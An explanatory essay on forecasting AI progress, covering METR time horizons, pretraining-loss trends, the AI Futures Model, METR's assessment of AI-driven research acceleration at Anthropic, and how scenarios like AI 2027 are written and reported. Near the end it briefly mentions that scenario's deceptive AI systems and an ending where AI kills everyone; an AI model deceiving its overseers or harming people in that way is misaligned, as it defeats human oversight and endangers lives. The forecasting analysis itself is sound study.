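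A task set is saturated when a model succeeds at nearly every task in it. The curve then has to extend beyond the longest tasks to reach the point where success falls to 50%. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 80% horizon remains more reliable for a while because it falls among shorter tasks, which are more plentiful. In the comments on *METR time horizons now 10x year*, one reader noticed that the 50% and 80% horizons had stopped rising in step. A real change in AI could cause this, but so could a shortage of long tasks.

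METR's list of results also has gaps, because a measurement takes at least one or two weeks and METR doesn't test every model. A flat stretch at the end of the graph may only mean that nobody has measured the latest systems.

METR responded in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the METR Capability Index and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. New tasks postpone saturation, but they can also change the slope, as the January revision did. A forecaster should refit the whole trend after each revision instead of adding new points to an old line.

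### Deciding whether a faster trend will last

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested four measures, including ECI and time horizon, for a change of slope. Three began rising faster around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers were also making heavier use of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The fourth measure, scores on the WeirdML benchmark, followed a single straight line. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions.

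*General capability* points out that ECI and time horizon might share a flaw, so the agreement among the three measures may be weaker evidence than it seems. Developers train models for the kind of work that benchmarks contain, so progress on both measures could have sped up in 2024 without an equal speedup in AI's broader abilities. The WeirdML result is consistent with this explanation, though it is only one test.

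Even a real acceleration may be temporary. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and that the trend would return to its old rate once reinforcement learning used as much computing power as pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. The acceleration would have moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year. A forecast that extended the faster rate would then be further off each year.

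So far, forecasters have erred more by expecting a return to the old rate than by expecting the faster trend to continue. In early 2025, Todd was unsure whether the faster trend would continue and often chose numbers halfway between the two. AI stayed on the faster trend. A halfway number also hides the disagreement between the trends, because the forecaster may think it less likely than the number either trend gives. It is better to work out a date for each trend and say how likely each trend is.

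Todd's other mistake was to read a logarithmic trend as a linear one. If a benchmark score has doubled from 2% to 4%, a step of the same size takes a score of 10% to 20%, not 12%. The same mistake is easy to make with time horizon graphs. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.1 adds 1.6 hours, but the next doubling adds 3.1 and the one after that adds 6.2. Someone who makes this mistake will underestimate progress by a growing margin. Percentages can't double past 100%, so near the top it makes more sense to double the odds, which takes a score from 50% to 67% and then to 80%.

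### From test tasks to real work

One critique of METR's well-known graph, Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, says that people who share it often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR doesn't accept that inference either. The tasks it tests are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and years of background knowledge. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

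METR's *Notes* lists some of its replies and checks. In January 2026 Thomas Kwa responded to misinterpretations of time horizon, and in March Alexander Barry examined how the results depend on modelling choices. METR also checked code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a popular software benchmark, and found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed its automatic tests.

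METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for the same trend in other kinds of work, such as self-driving and operating a computer, though often with less robust data. It found similar exponential growth, but the horizons differed greatly in length. If the growth rate is the same in every field, a shorter horizon in one field only delays when AI reaches a given horizon there. An AI whose horizon in some field is a sixteenth as long as its horizon in software is four doublings behind, or 16 months at a four-month doubling time.

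Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the rate is different for real work. He used data released by OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on tasks inside the two companies. For the same models, 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data through ECI were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. On 1 September 2026, the extrapolated horizon for the best models was 26.7 hours, while Naam's comparison puts the real figures at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

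A 33-fold gap is less dramatic than it sounds, because it is about five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time. Slower growth would matter much more. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. But five months is a short period, and an 80% standard is harsh on real work, which includes requests that nobody could fulfil. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, AI must succeed at 94% of the others to score 80% overall. Naam discusses impossible tasks in a reply to critics.

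Naam's figures are a good reason not to read METR's hours as hours of ordinary office work, but they are weaker evidence that progress on real work is slow. Naam acknowledges that METR understands the gap and is trying to close it. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A milestone that depends on judgement, such as replacing AI researchers, could therefore arrive later than a trend in coding tasks implies.

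### Has the trend in pretraining loss broken?

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports a different kind of trend. It measures how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, before reinforcement learning. The pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each small piece of text that actually came next. This loss is the logarithm of the model's perplexity. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it a quarter has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better.

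*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. It fits two straight lines to the losses, and the lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls by 0.12 in nine months, which is more than it would fall in four years at the old rate.

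The sevenfold figure depends heavily on how flat the earlier line was. If the old rate lasted four years and the new one nine months, the average over the whole period is about 0.043 a year, and the recent rate is less than four times that. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's own estimates range from four to ten times, depending on the fit.

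gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI was probably catching up. On this view, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The new rate would end when the backlog did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years, which fits a long stall followed by a recovery.

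The break could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in its tokenizer, the program that divides text into pieces. But the tokenizer changed with GPT-4o in 2024, so that can't easily explain a steep fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the graph's shape might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small.

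Techkoll reports no matching break in two other measures, ECI and METR's index. Loss leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, which can improve a model enormously. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. AI could therefore improve quickly while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. In early December, METR researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, which affects benchmark results but not loss.

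Evidence from a second company is mixed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. That supports the idea that some of OpenAI's break was a recovery, but it doesn't rule out a wider acceleration, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had already found on other evidence.

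Nobody can yet turn the loss trend into a date for AGI, because nobody knows what loss AGI would correspond to. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the limitations that Pachocki acknowledges, including that the floor on loss is unknown. Some text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader, so loss must eventually stop falling, and a straight-line extrapolation will then fail.

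OpenAI's pretraining clearly improved unusually fast in 2026. The case for a lasting sevenfold acceleration is much weaker, because it rests on only 13 models and the speedup has a plausible one-off cause. The next few models should help settle whether the faster rate will last. Another year at that rate would lower the loss by about 0.16, compared with about 0.02 at the old rate. If OpenAI was catching up, the curve should start to flatten once the company has used up the backlog.

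## Building a quantitative model of AI progress

A quantitative model of AI progress represents the causes of progress separately, usually as computing power, research labour and algorithms, so a forecaster can change one and calculate the effect. A trend line doesn't include these causes, so the forecaster has to adjust it by hand if AI companies run short of chips or AI begins to do their research.

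A model can also include feedback, in which better AI does more of the research and the research produces better AI. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling in the efficiency of its algorithms doubles the research it does in a month. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, it arrives in three-quarters of the time. Starting with a six-month doubling, an infinite number of doublings would take 24 months in total. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, it takes one and a half times as long to arrive, and progress slows down even though AI does all the research. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much more research each doubling takes than the last.

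### Biological anchors and takeoff speeds

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft model that became a standard starting point for arguments about timelines. It forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The model had four parts:

1. The amount of computation needed to train such an AI with the algorithms of 2020.
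2. The speed at which better algorithms reduce that amount.
3. The falling price of computation.
4. The most that a developer would spend on training one AI.

In Cotra's model, transformative AI becomes possible in the year when a developer can afford the computation needed to train it. The amount of computation needed was the hardest part to estimate because nobody had trained such an AI, so Cotra used comparisons with biology, or "anchors". A human brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ in the first thirty years of life. All the brains in the history of animal evolution may have performed about 10⁴¹. Cotra added several anchors between these extremes and weighted them all by plausibility.

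The model's median was around 2050. Two years later Cotra moved it to 2040, partly because she now thought AI capable of automating research would be enough to transform the world. The model had also badly underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, but Epoch AI later estimated that the halving time for language models had been about eight months. Over a decade, halving every eight months cuts the requirement about 33,000-fold, compared with 16-fold for halving every two and a half years.

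Cotra's model assumed that algorithms would improve at the same rate however good AI became. Tom Davidson, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, dropped that assumption in 2023. In Davidson's model, AI gradually takes over tasks in research and the wider economy, the extra research improves chips and algorithms, and those improvements let AI take over more tasks. The model's central estimate for the length of "takeoff", the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of it, was about three years. Nobody can score that estimate yet, but the model's calendar dates now look wrong because Davidson's estimate of the computation needed to train such AI drew on Cotra's.

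### The dispute over the *AI 2027* model

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, came with a timelines model. One version extrapolated METR's time horizon and gave a lot of weight to a curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. titotal published a long critique of the model that June.

titotal objected mainly to that curve, whose formula makes it reach infinity at a fixed date almost regardless of the data. If the first doubling takes four months, the curve goes from a 3.1-hour horizon to one working year in 25 months. Starting from one second, a horizon 11,000 times shorter, it takes only about 36 months. titotal also found that the curve fitted METR's earlier measurements badly and that parts of the code didn't match the written description. More broadly, titotal complained that an elaborate simulation had made what was mostly guesswork look rigorous.

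Eli Lifland, who co-authored the model, accepted several of the errors and corrected them, but defended the idea of accelerating growth. Someone who can manage a one-year project may need to learn very little to manage a two-year one, so later doublings could well be easier. This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but a forecaster can't use it to decide whether each doubling should be 2% or 10% shorter than the last.

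The model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030, to allow for mistakes nobody had found. Lifland and colleagues report that by August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

In December 2025 the team replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model, which forecast the full automation of coding about three years later than the old model had. Most of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before full automation. Within a year, METR's evidence from Anthropic contradicted that assumption.

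### How the AI Futures Model works

The model forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones. The first is the automated coder, followed by the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) and superintelligence. TED-AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) measures progress in effective compute, which combines bigger training runs and better algorithms in one number. The gain between two AI models is how many times the older model's computing power developers would have needed to match the newer model using the older algorithms. If the newer model used twice as much computing power, and its algorithms needed only half as much for the same result, effective compute grew fourfold.

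A simulation repeats the following steps, moving forward a little in time with each pass:

1. Add together the coding done by people and by AI.
2. Combine the coding with the chips available for experiments to find how many experiments researchers can run.
3. Multiply by "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments that teach the researcher something useful.
4. Convert the results into better algorithms, with each improvement harder to find than the last.
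5. Combine the algorithms with the computing power used for training to get the new level of effective compute, which makes AI better at coding and at research taste.

Research taste matters because AI with better taste can learn more from the same chips. Lifland's median assumption is that a top researcher's taste is worth four times a typical researcher's. In the model, the time from an automated coder to superintelligence depends largely on how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute.

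Each author supplies a range for every uncertain number. The computer picks a value from each range, runs the simulation, records the dates of the milestones, then repeats this with new values. If 300 of 1,000 runs reach a milestone by the end of 2028, the estimated chance of reaching it by then is 30%. The spread of dates reflects uncertainty in the inputs, but not the chance that the model's steps are wrong.

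### Anchoring the model to real measurements

The simulation depends on an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder requires. The original version estimated this from time horizon alone. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two alternatives, coding speed-up and revenue.

Coding speed-up, or uplift, is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecaster extrapolates the excess over 1:

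months = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings, so the automated coder arrives 21 months later, in May 2028. The full model gives similar results. The date depends heavily on whose measurement of uplift the forecaster believes:

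| Source of the current uplift | Uplift | Doubling time | Months to an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of a METR study | 1.04 | 5 months | 44 |
| Kokotajlo's estimate | 2 | 5 months | 21 |
| Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 4 | 3.5 months | 9 |

METR thinks its study understated the uplift, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees probably overstate it. A constant exaggeration would affect the level of uplift more than the doubling time, but employees may exaggerate more as they grow more excited about the tools.

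The revenue method uses the leading AI company's annual sales, which have risen tenfold for every 15 points on ECI. A forecaster who thinks a company with an automated coder would earn 100 times as much as today's leader would predict that the index must rise 30 points first. At 15 points a year, that takes two years. Sales are easier to measure than uplift, but they also rise when a company moves chips from research to serving customers.

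The three methods gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which made him more confident. This agreement was weak evidence, because one person had guessed the inputs for all three and they all fed into the same simulation. The authors admit that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

The median dates for an automated coder moved earlier throughout the model's first eight months. The first two rows come from the AI Futures Project's April update:

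| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Although they shared a model, Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed far more about late dates than early ones. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, while Lifland's forecast didn't reach 90% until October 2070. Lifland allowed for undiscovered flaws in the model and for shortages of training data, which it doesn't represent separately. Their co-author Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. All these forecasts are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down.

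### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The model's most important assumption, how much AI already speeds up AI research, is also one of the hardest for outsiders to check. METR got a much closer look between 12 August and 29 October 2026, when the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and the use of AI.

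METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

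Adding other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors'. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results from Anthropic's public models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible.

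AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI's own contributions. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that Mythos might owe its performance to an unusually large, unsustainable increase in training compute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", though other causes had probably contributed more in late 2025. AI still couldn't by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but researchers reported "signs of life".

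Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and information about possible bottlenecks. METR says much of it was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

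Outsiders therefore have decent evidence that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose faster, but must mostly trust METR about the cause. The cause matters more than the faster rise itself for a forecast with feedback, because an acceleration that comes from AI can build on itself, while one that comes from a temporary change in something else probably can't.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

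*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Effective compute grows through larger training runs and better algorithms, and AI researchers speed up only the algorithmic improvements. If algorithms used to supply half of the growth, they must improve three times as fast for total growth to double. If they used to supply two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra settles on two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its cause.

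Finding better algorithms takes both labour and chips for experiments. A simple economic formula, Cobb–Douglas, treats the two as equally important:

speed of discovery = √(labour × chips for experiments)

With the same chips, discovering algorithms two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour. The easier discoveries also run out sooner, so Cotra thinks that after several months at the new pace, AI may need to multiply labour by about ten to sustain it. This is like giving each researcher ten days of working time per calendar day, which is far more useful than hiring nine more people per researcher. Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly 12-fold uplift.

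Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. The match with the staff reports is encouraging, but the staff may exaggerate, and the calculation depends on the square root in the formula.

### How the forecasters used the assessment

Lifland and colleagues read METR's findings as implying that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. One way to get this figure is to credit AI with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the three authors' inputs, Kokotajlo's, had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

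They responded by keeping only the simulated runs that matched the new estimate. They also made simpler forecasts that didn't use the full model:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, matching runs only | Median February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Rising research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
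| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The straight-line forecast assumes that the recent pace continues without further acceleration, and it still puts SAR in 2027. The dates are less independent than they look, because most of them rely on information from one company about one unusual year.

The matching runs give the earliest date partly because they contain more capable AI. In the median matching run, AI had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests research taste, Anthropic's Opus 5 did as well as expert humans on tasks with checkable answers. But METR had found that AI couldn't yet contribute much by itself to the most important parts of model training, which is some reason to doubt that the matching runs describe the real world. When the forecasters also required the runs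 to have a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted dates became later.

### A toy version with 1,000 runs

Suppose an imaginary forecaster runs a model 1,000 times before METR's report and sorts the results by how much AI speeds up progress in November 2026:

| AI-driven speed-up | Runs | Runs with SAR by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.1 | 500 | 25 |
| 1.1 to 1.3 | 300 | 60 |
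| 1.3 to 1.7 | 162 | 81 |
| 1.7 or more | 38 | 34 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 |

The original forecast gives SAR a 20% chance by the end of 2027. METR's report then suggests a speed-up of 1.7, so the forecaster discards the 962 runs below that level. Of the 38 that remain, 34 reach SAR in time, so the forecast rises to 89%.

This treats an uncertain estimate as if it were exact. If the forecaster keeps every run with a speed-up of at least 1.3, 200 runs remain, and 115 of them (58%) reach SAR in time. A better method would keep all the runs and weight each one by how likely METR would have been to report what it did if that run were true.

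Weighting can't correct a mistake in the model's structure, because every run contains it. All 38 surviving runs produce the speed-up through causes that the model includes. If the real cause was something the model leaves out, such as a sudden increase in experiments, those runs match the November figure for the wrong reason and may be useless for predicting 2027.

The forecaster should therefore ask whether the model failed. Suppose that before the report they thought it 90% likely that the model was basically sound. The result had a 3.8% chance if the model was sound, and they think it had a 30% chance if the model was missing something important. Multiplying each prior probability by the matching chance gives 0.9 × 0.038, or 0.034, for a sound model and 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.030, for a flawed one. The probability that the model is sound therefore drops from 90% to 0.034 / (0.034 + 0.030), or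 53%.

If the forecaster would give SAR a 30% chance without the model, the combined forecast is 0.53 × 89% + 0.47 × 30%, or about 61%. That is still three times the original forecast, but far below the model's 89%. The forecast made without the model could also be higher than 89%, because a model that has just underestimated AI may be missing something that makes SAR arrive even sooner than in the surviving runs.

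Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had failed but reached no strong conclusions. They were right to publish the simpler forecasts beside the February date, and until they find the fault, that date deserves less weight than the simpler forecasts. Mowshowitz thinks many forecasters should have updated their expectations before the report. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, but six weeks before METR published, Anthropic's public documentation for Opus 5.5 had estimated at least 1.5.

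### Why some forecasters still expect a longer wait

Ege Erdil's timeline is longer because he thinks a fixed stock of chips will limit how much AI can speed up its own development. Researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they test it at scale. A company with a million automated researchers and the same number of chips would soon have a long queue of experiments waiting for chips.

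Cotra's formula has no such limit, because enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of chips. Other formulas treat labour and chips as things that researchers must use together. A simple example is

speed of discovery = 2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/chips)

with both quantities measured as multiples of their old levels. These are the results if the chips stay the same:

| Labour | Speed with Cotra's formula | Speed if labour and chips must go together |
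|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |

Under the stricter formula, no amount of labour can double the speed of algorithmic progress. METR's assessment is evidence against a limit that tight, because if AI labour alone has made algorithms improve two to three times as fast, progress has already exceeded it. A looser limit could still allow today's acceleration and prevent a much larger one.

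Labour may not be the only cause of the acceleration, however. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that more computing power for experiments is a likely cause. METR ruled out faster growth only in *training* compute, which is a separate use of chips. Under either formula, four times the labour and four times the chips make discovery four times as fast, so if a company had many more chips for experiments, much less help from AI would be enough to explain its progress. Tadepalli initially endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with that position after more thought.

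Tadepalli also objects to treating the step from SAR to TED-AI as another stage of AI research. An AI that excels at designing AI may still need data from medicine, law or management, and collecting it could depend on people and slow real-world processes. METR's assessment contains no evidence about that step, so someone who already expected AI to stall there has little reason to change their mind about superintelligence, even if they now expect SAR much sooner. In August, Halstead made a small allowance for such delays by setting a six-month minimum between an automated coder and TED-AI in a quarter of the simulated runs.

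Anthropic could help settle the argument about chips by publishing how much computing power its experiments used each month. Otherwise, its progress in 2027 will provide a slower test. If AI labour is driving the acceleration and the effect compounds, AECI should rise even faster than it did in 2026. If extra experiments are driving it, the pace should level off once the supply of chips for them grows more slowly.

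## Publishing and revising a forecast

A survey, panel or model produces a distribution of dates, but readers often see only one year from it. How much more they see depends on where the forecaster publishes and what other people repeat.

A research paper has room for the full details of a forecast. The paper on the 2023 ESPAI gives the wording of the questions, the results for each format and a probability for every year. But papers take a long time to publish, and the results of the next ESPAI took more than a year to appear.

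A dashboard is a web page that displays the current forecast, usually as a curve. The AI Futures Project's dashboard also lets visitors change the model's assumptions and see how the dates change. Anyone who explores the page can see how uncertain the forecast is, but a hurried visitor will copy whatever number appears when it opens.

Blog updates are better for explaining what changed. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project said it was tentatively planning to publish one every quarter. A regular schedule is useful because when a forecaster writes only after dramatic news, readers don't know whether the forecast changed during the quiet months.

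On a podcast, the forecaster has time to give reasons and the host can challenge them, but listeners may remember only the host's introduction. In 2025 Ross Douthat, host of the New York Times podcast Interesting Times, gave no probability when he introduced Kokotajlo's forecast as suggesting that by 2027 "some kind of machine god may be with us".

A scenario tells the story of one possible future. It shows how one event could lead to another better than other forms of forecast do, but it is worse at showing uncertainty because it leaves out every other future. A New York Times column about *AI 2027*, republished in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), opened with "The year is 2027" and described spies and deceptive AI systems in the present tense. Readers did not learn until the second paragraph that a nonprofit had imagined these scenes.

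### Writing a scenario

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* because it thought there were no good scenarios that followed events all the way through, as Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They used a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

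AI 2027 first ended with a race that goes badly. Its authors then added a more hopeful branch, in which people slow down, starting from roughly the same premises. They aimed for predictive accuracy, though they called the task impossible and compared it to predicting the course of a third world war. They thought it worth attempting because writers notice questions they would otherwise miss when they have to tell a complete story, and because other people can check concrete predictions later.

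The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wanted to cover a range of futures for policymakers instead of describing the likeliest one. Its published method has five steps:

1. List the factors that could change major decisions about AI. The team found 25 and kept the nine that were most independent of one another, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast.
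2. Treat each factor as a yes-or-no question. Nine questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations of answers.
3. Discard combinations that are inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, the team ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, which removes 128 combinations.
4. Group the remaining combinations into about ten storylines and draft each one year by year. Some share the same early years until an event separates them.
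5. Revise the drafts with outside experts. The team consulted 20 people from academia, civil society and government. After their comments, it gave the arms race two endings, one with a war and one with a long rivalry.

The centre decided against giving each scenario a probability because it wanted readers to think about all of them. Without probabilities, though, readers can't tell likely scenarios from remote ones. They also can't judge how likely an outcome is by counting the scenarios that end in it, because the team chose scenarios partly for their relevance to policy. For example, it left out the possibility that powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not misused on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more to policymakers.

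The centre's scenarios and *AI 2027* aren't independent evidence, because Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 experts and the centre used *AI 2027*'s estimates of computing power as an upper limit for some of its own.

Some scenarios are proposals rather than forecasts. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes a decade of slower, more transparent AI development. Rodriguez and Cox explain in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours that it is a proposal, not a prediction. A plan can look identical to a forecast, so writers should say at the top when a scenario is a plan.

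### Why a detailed story is unlikely to come true

The probability that two events both happen is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A).

The last term can't be more than 1, so the two events together can't be more likely than A alone. Each further event lowers the probability, unless it is certain given the others.

The plot of *AI 2027* has many such events. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises some of them: coding agents speed up AI research, China steals the leading American model, and the two countries cut corners on safety as they race. If a story contains ten developments, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With thirty developments, it is about 0.1%.

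Each added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true in full, but readers easily get the opposite impression because details make a story easier to picture. They may also make too much of a single mistake. If a scenario includes China stealing an AI model and the theft never happens, superintelligence could still arrive on the predicted date. An author can help by publishing separate probabilities for the few developments that matter most.

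Writing a story one period at a time can also make it too fast. Suppose progress requires five steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking a year. A writer who always chooses the more likely outcome for each step will finish the story in 15 months, but the chance that all five steps are quick is only 8%. The most likely total, which is also the median, is 33 months, with three quick steps and two slow ones.

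A writer can avoid this by forecasting the date separately, perhaps with a model, and fitting the story to that date. But models can produce the same discrepancy. In this example, the median length of each step is three months, so a single run with every input at its median takes 15 months, less than half the median of the full set of simulations.

### A title with a year in it

Kokotajlo's median for AGI, meaning top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), was 2027 when the team began drafting *AI 2027* in January 2024. By the time it came out in April 2025, his median was 2028, and some of his co-authors' medians were later.

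Alexander's launch post had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He explained that the team had kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander's own median was later, and he suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means there is about a one in five chance that events move at least that quickly.

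The authors were open about their uncertainty from the day they published the scenario. But the title gave the year without the uncertainty, and titles reach more people than the text does. The authors added the note about most likely years and medians to the introduction only in November 2025.

*Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, published by Forethought in March 2026, shows how different those two years can be. At that point Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year for TED-AI to arrive, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, his 10th percentile was in 2027 and his 90th was after 2050. Ord argues that a policymaker who heard "four years" would imagine something like three to five, and that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

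A forecaster's median can also move later without the forecaster changing their mind. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 28% chance that TED-AI would arrive during the current US presidential term and a 35% chance that it would arrive during the next. If the current term ends in January 2029 without TED-AI and Kokotajlo has learned nothing else, 72% of the original probability remains. Half of that is 36%, so his new median would be around January 2033, when the next term ends. Newspapers could report a delay of two years or more, although the original forecast had already allowed for it.

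### The retreat of January 2026

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that "things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", and gave a new date of around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. On 31 December the team released its new AI Futures Model, which the press covered. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and then revised the estimate to 75%.

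The Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", in a story republished as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The story gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, as did The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The magazine Inc. began its article *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) by stating that Kokotajlo had "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In the scenario, AI kills everyone in only one of the two endings, in 2030.

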